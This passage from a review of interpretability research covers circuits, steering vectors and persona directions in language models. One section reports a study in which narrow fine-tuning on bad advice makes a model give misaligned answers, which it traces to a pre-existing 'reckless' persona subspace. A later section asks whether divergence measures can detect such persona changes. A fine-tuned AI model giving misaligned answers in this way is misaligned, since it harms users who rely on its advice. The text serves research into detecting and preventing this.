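These numbers overstate the problem for language models. A circuit that can compute exclusive-or by itself may not be the one the full network uses, and it only has to give the right output for four combinations of inputs. When the researchers trained networks on several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, though it did not fall significantly further beyond four functions. Testing a wider range of behaviour can therefore rule out some explanations. But the number of explanations rose steeply with network size, and no network in the main experiments had only one circuit interpretation.

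Makou and colleagues suggest that many of these differences may not matter. They searched for circuits in five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using a task in which the model repeats an earlier sequence of words. The circuits differed between rarer and more common words, but they also differed between repeated searches with equally common words. Connections found with one group of words also helped with the others, and in the four larger models a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

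Finding different circuits for "shy" and "outgoing" would not prove that a model processes the two traits differently. Researchers would need to test each circuit on the other trait's prompts.

The opposite mistake is to treat a general-purpose circuit as specific to one task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) used two search methods to find circuits for six tasks, from addition to science questions, in five models. With one method, disabling a task's own circuit of attention heads and MLPs reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points.

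The two methods also produced different circuits for the same task, with an average overlap of 0.23 on a scale where 1 means identical. The first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks but varied between examples. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons in an example's circuit also appeared in at least half of the other examples' circuits. A persona experiment therefore needs controls for specificity. Disabling the supposed shyness components should undo the effect of "You are shy" more than disabling the components for "You are tidy" does, and it should not impair the model's arithmetic.

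### Different directions with the same effect

Steering results are also consistent with many different directions. At the last layer, the log-odds of "Yes" are $d\cdot h$, where $h$ is the activation and $d$ is the output weights. Adding $\alpha v$ to $h$ changes the log-odds by $\alpha\, d\cdot v$, so any two directions with the same $d\cdot v$ have the same effect on that answer. If the activation has 4,096 components, $v$ can vary in 4,095 dimensions without changing this effect. Testing 100 different pairs of answers would still leave at least 3,996 such dimensions.

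Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, extend the argument to earlier layers. For small changes, the effect of steering on the logits is approximately $\alpha J v$, where the matrix $J$ contains each logit's sensitivity to each component of the activation. If $J v_0 = 0$ for some other direction $v_0$, then

$$J(v+v_0) = Jv$$

and no output can distinguish $v$ from $v+v_0$.

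In tests of five traits, including politeness and agreeableness, in two models, adding a random direction perpendicular to the steering direction changed the trait scores by an average of only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. Directions extracted in two different ways for the same trait also gave similar scores, even though their cosine similarity ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. The scores would also be similar if neither direction changed the trait much.

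These directions affected the logits differently. In the Qwen model, steering towards formality moved the next-token logits a distance of 43.7 from their original values. Adding a perpendicular direction of the same size moved them another 40.9. The trait classifiers missed most of this difference. The experiment is good evidence that a trait score can't identify a unique direction, but it doesn't show that token probabilities can't distinguish the directions tested.

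### A persona subspace behind emergent misalignment

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) comes unusually close to meeting all four conditions, though it covers fine-tuning rather than persona prompts. Its subject is how narrow training causes emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

Nadaf found a candidate cause before any such training. The model read the same reply after a system prompt describing a reckless writer and after one describing a careful writer. Because the reply was identical, its wording could not explain the difference in the model's activations. The main directions of this difference form a subspace, a set of directions that researchers can add or remove together. The subspaces for medicine, finance, sport and code overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with 0.0008 expected by chance.

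Adding the leading direction to the original model raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 45.4%, while adding a random direction of the same size produced none. Removing the subspace throughout training on bad financial advice cut the share from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random subspace left it at 27.5%. Removing the subspace also reduced the share when the model was trained on extreme-sports advice.

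Removal after training was much less effective, reducing misaligned answers by about a third, from 27.9% to 17.7%. The trained behaviour may also use other routes, or this intervention may have been too weak to block the one that Nadaf found. Removing the subspace during training also stopped the model from learning the bad financial advice, so it may have removed the ability to play any reckless character. All the experiments used one model, and the random subspace probably mattered less to the model's normal processing.

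The study also examined whether a persona direction could change who seems to be speaking while leaving predictions on reference text almost unchanged. If it could, researchers might see almost no KL divergence on ordinary text after a large change of persona. Nadaf changed the weights by a distance $\varepsilon$ along persona-related directions and measured the divergence from the original model on 64 passages of 512 tokens. For small changes,

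$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\beta}$$

Normally $\beta$ is 2, but it would be higher for a direction in which small changes had almost no effect on predictions. It was measured at 2.001 for the persona directions and 2.002 for random ones. The persona directions also had 6.9 times as much total curvature as the random ones, so on average a small change along them altered predictions more than a change of the same size in a random direction.

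This suggests that divergence on ordinary text can detect a persona change. Nadaf took the weight directions from models already trained to misbehave, but $\beta$ was also 2.001 for the persona directions in the activations.

A low divergence doesn't rule out a change of persona. With $\beta = 2$, a change one-tenth as large produces one-hundredth of the divergence. Averaging over text can also hide an effect. If a persona adds 0.5 nats of divergence at one token in a hundred and none elsewhere, the average is 0.005 nats. Researchers therefore need to test passages where shy and outgoing speakers would say different things.

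### When a partial explanation is enough

A causal explanation can be useful without being unique or complete. Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that an explanation only needs to predict a model's behaviour or help people control it. They report that Wu and colleagues relied partly on this view to defend their patching method against the warning about dormant pathways.

This standard is reasonable for a limited practical goal. A company that wants to stop a chatbot from being rude needs an intervention that works across its users' conversations without damaging other abilities. It doesn't matter whether a different direction would work equally well. An incomplete explanation can also be enough. If a direction accounts for 60% of a persona's effect on new prompts, researchers can use it to reduce that effect, provided they don't assume the other 40% has gone too.

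Some competing explanations make the same predictions in every case, so there is no need to choose between them. Méloux and colleagues give the example of Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world differently. Models A and B, however, make the same predictions only for the cases already tested. A developer might remove the internal variable behind a model's reckless questionnaire answers and conclude that the model will now give cautious financial advice. That conclusion would be right if the model worked like A but wrong if it worked like B.
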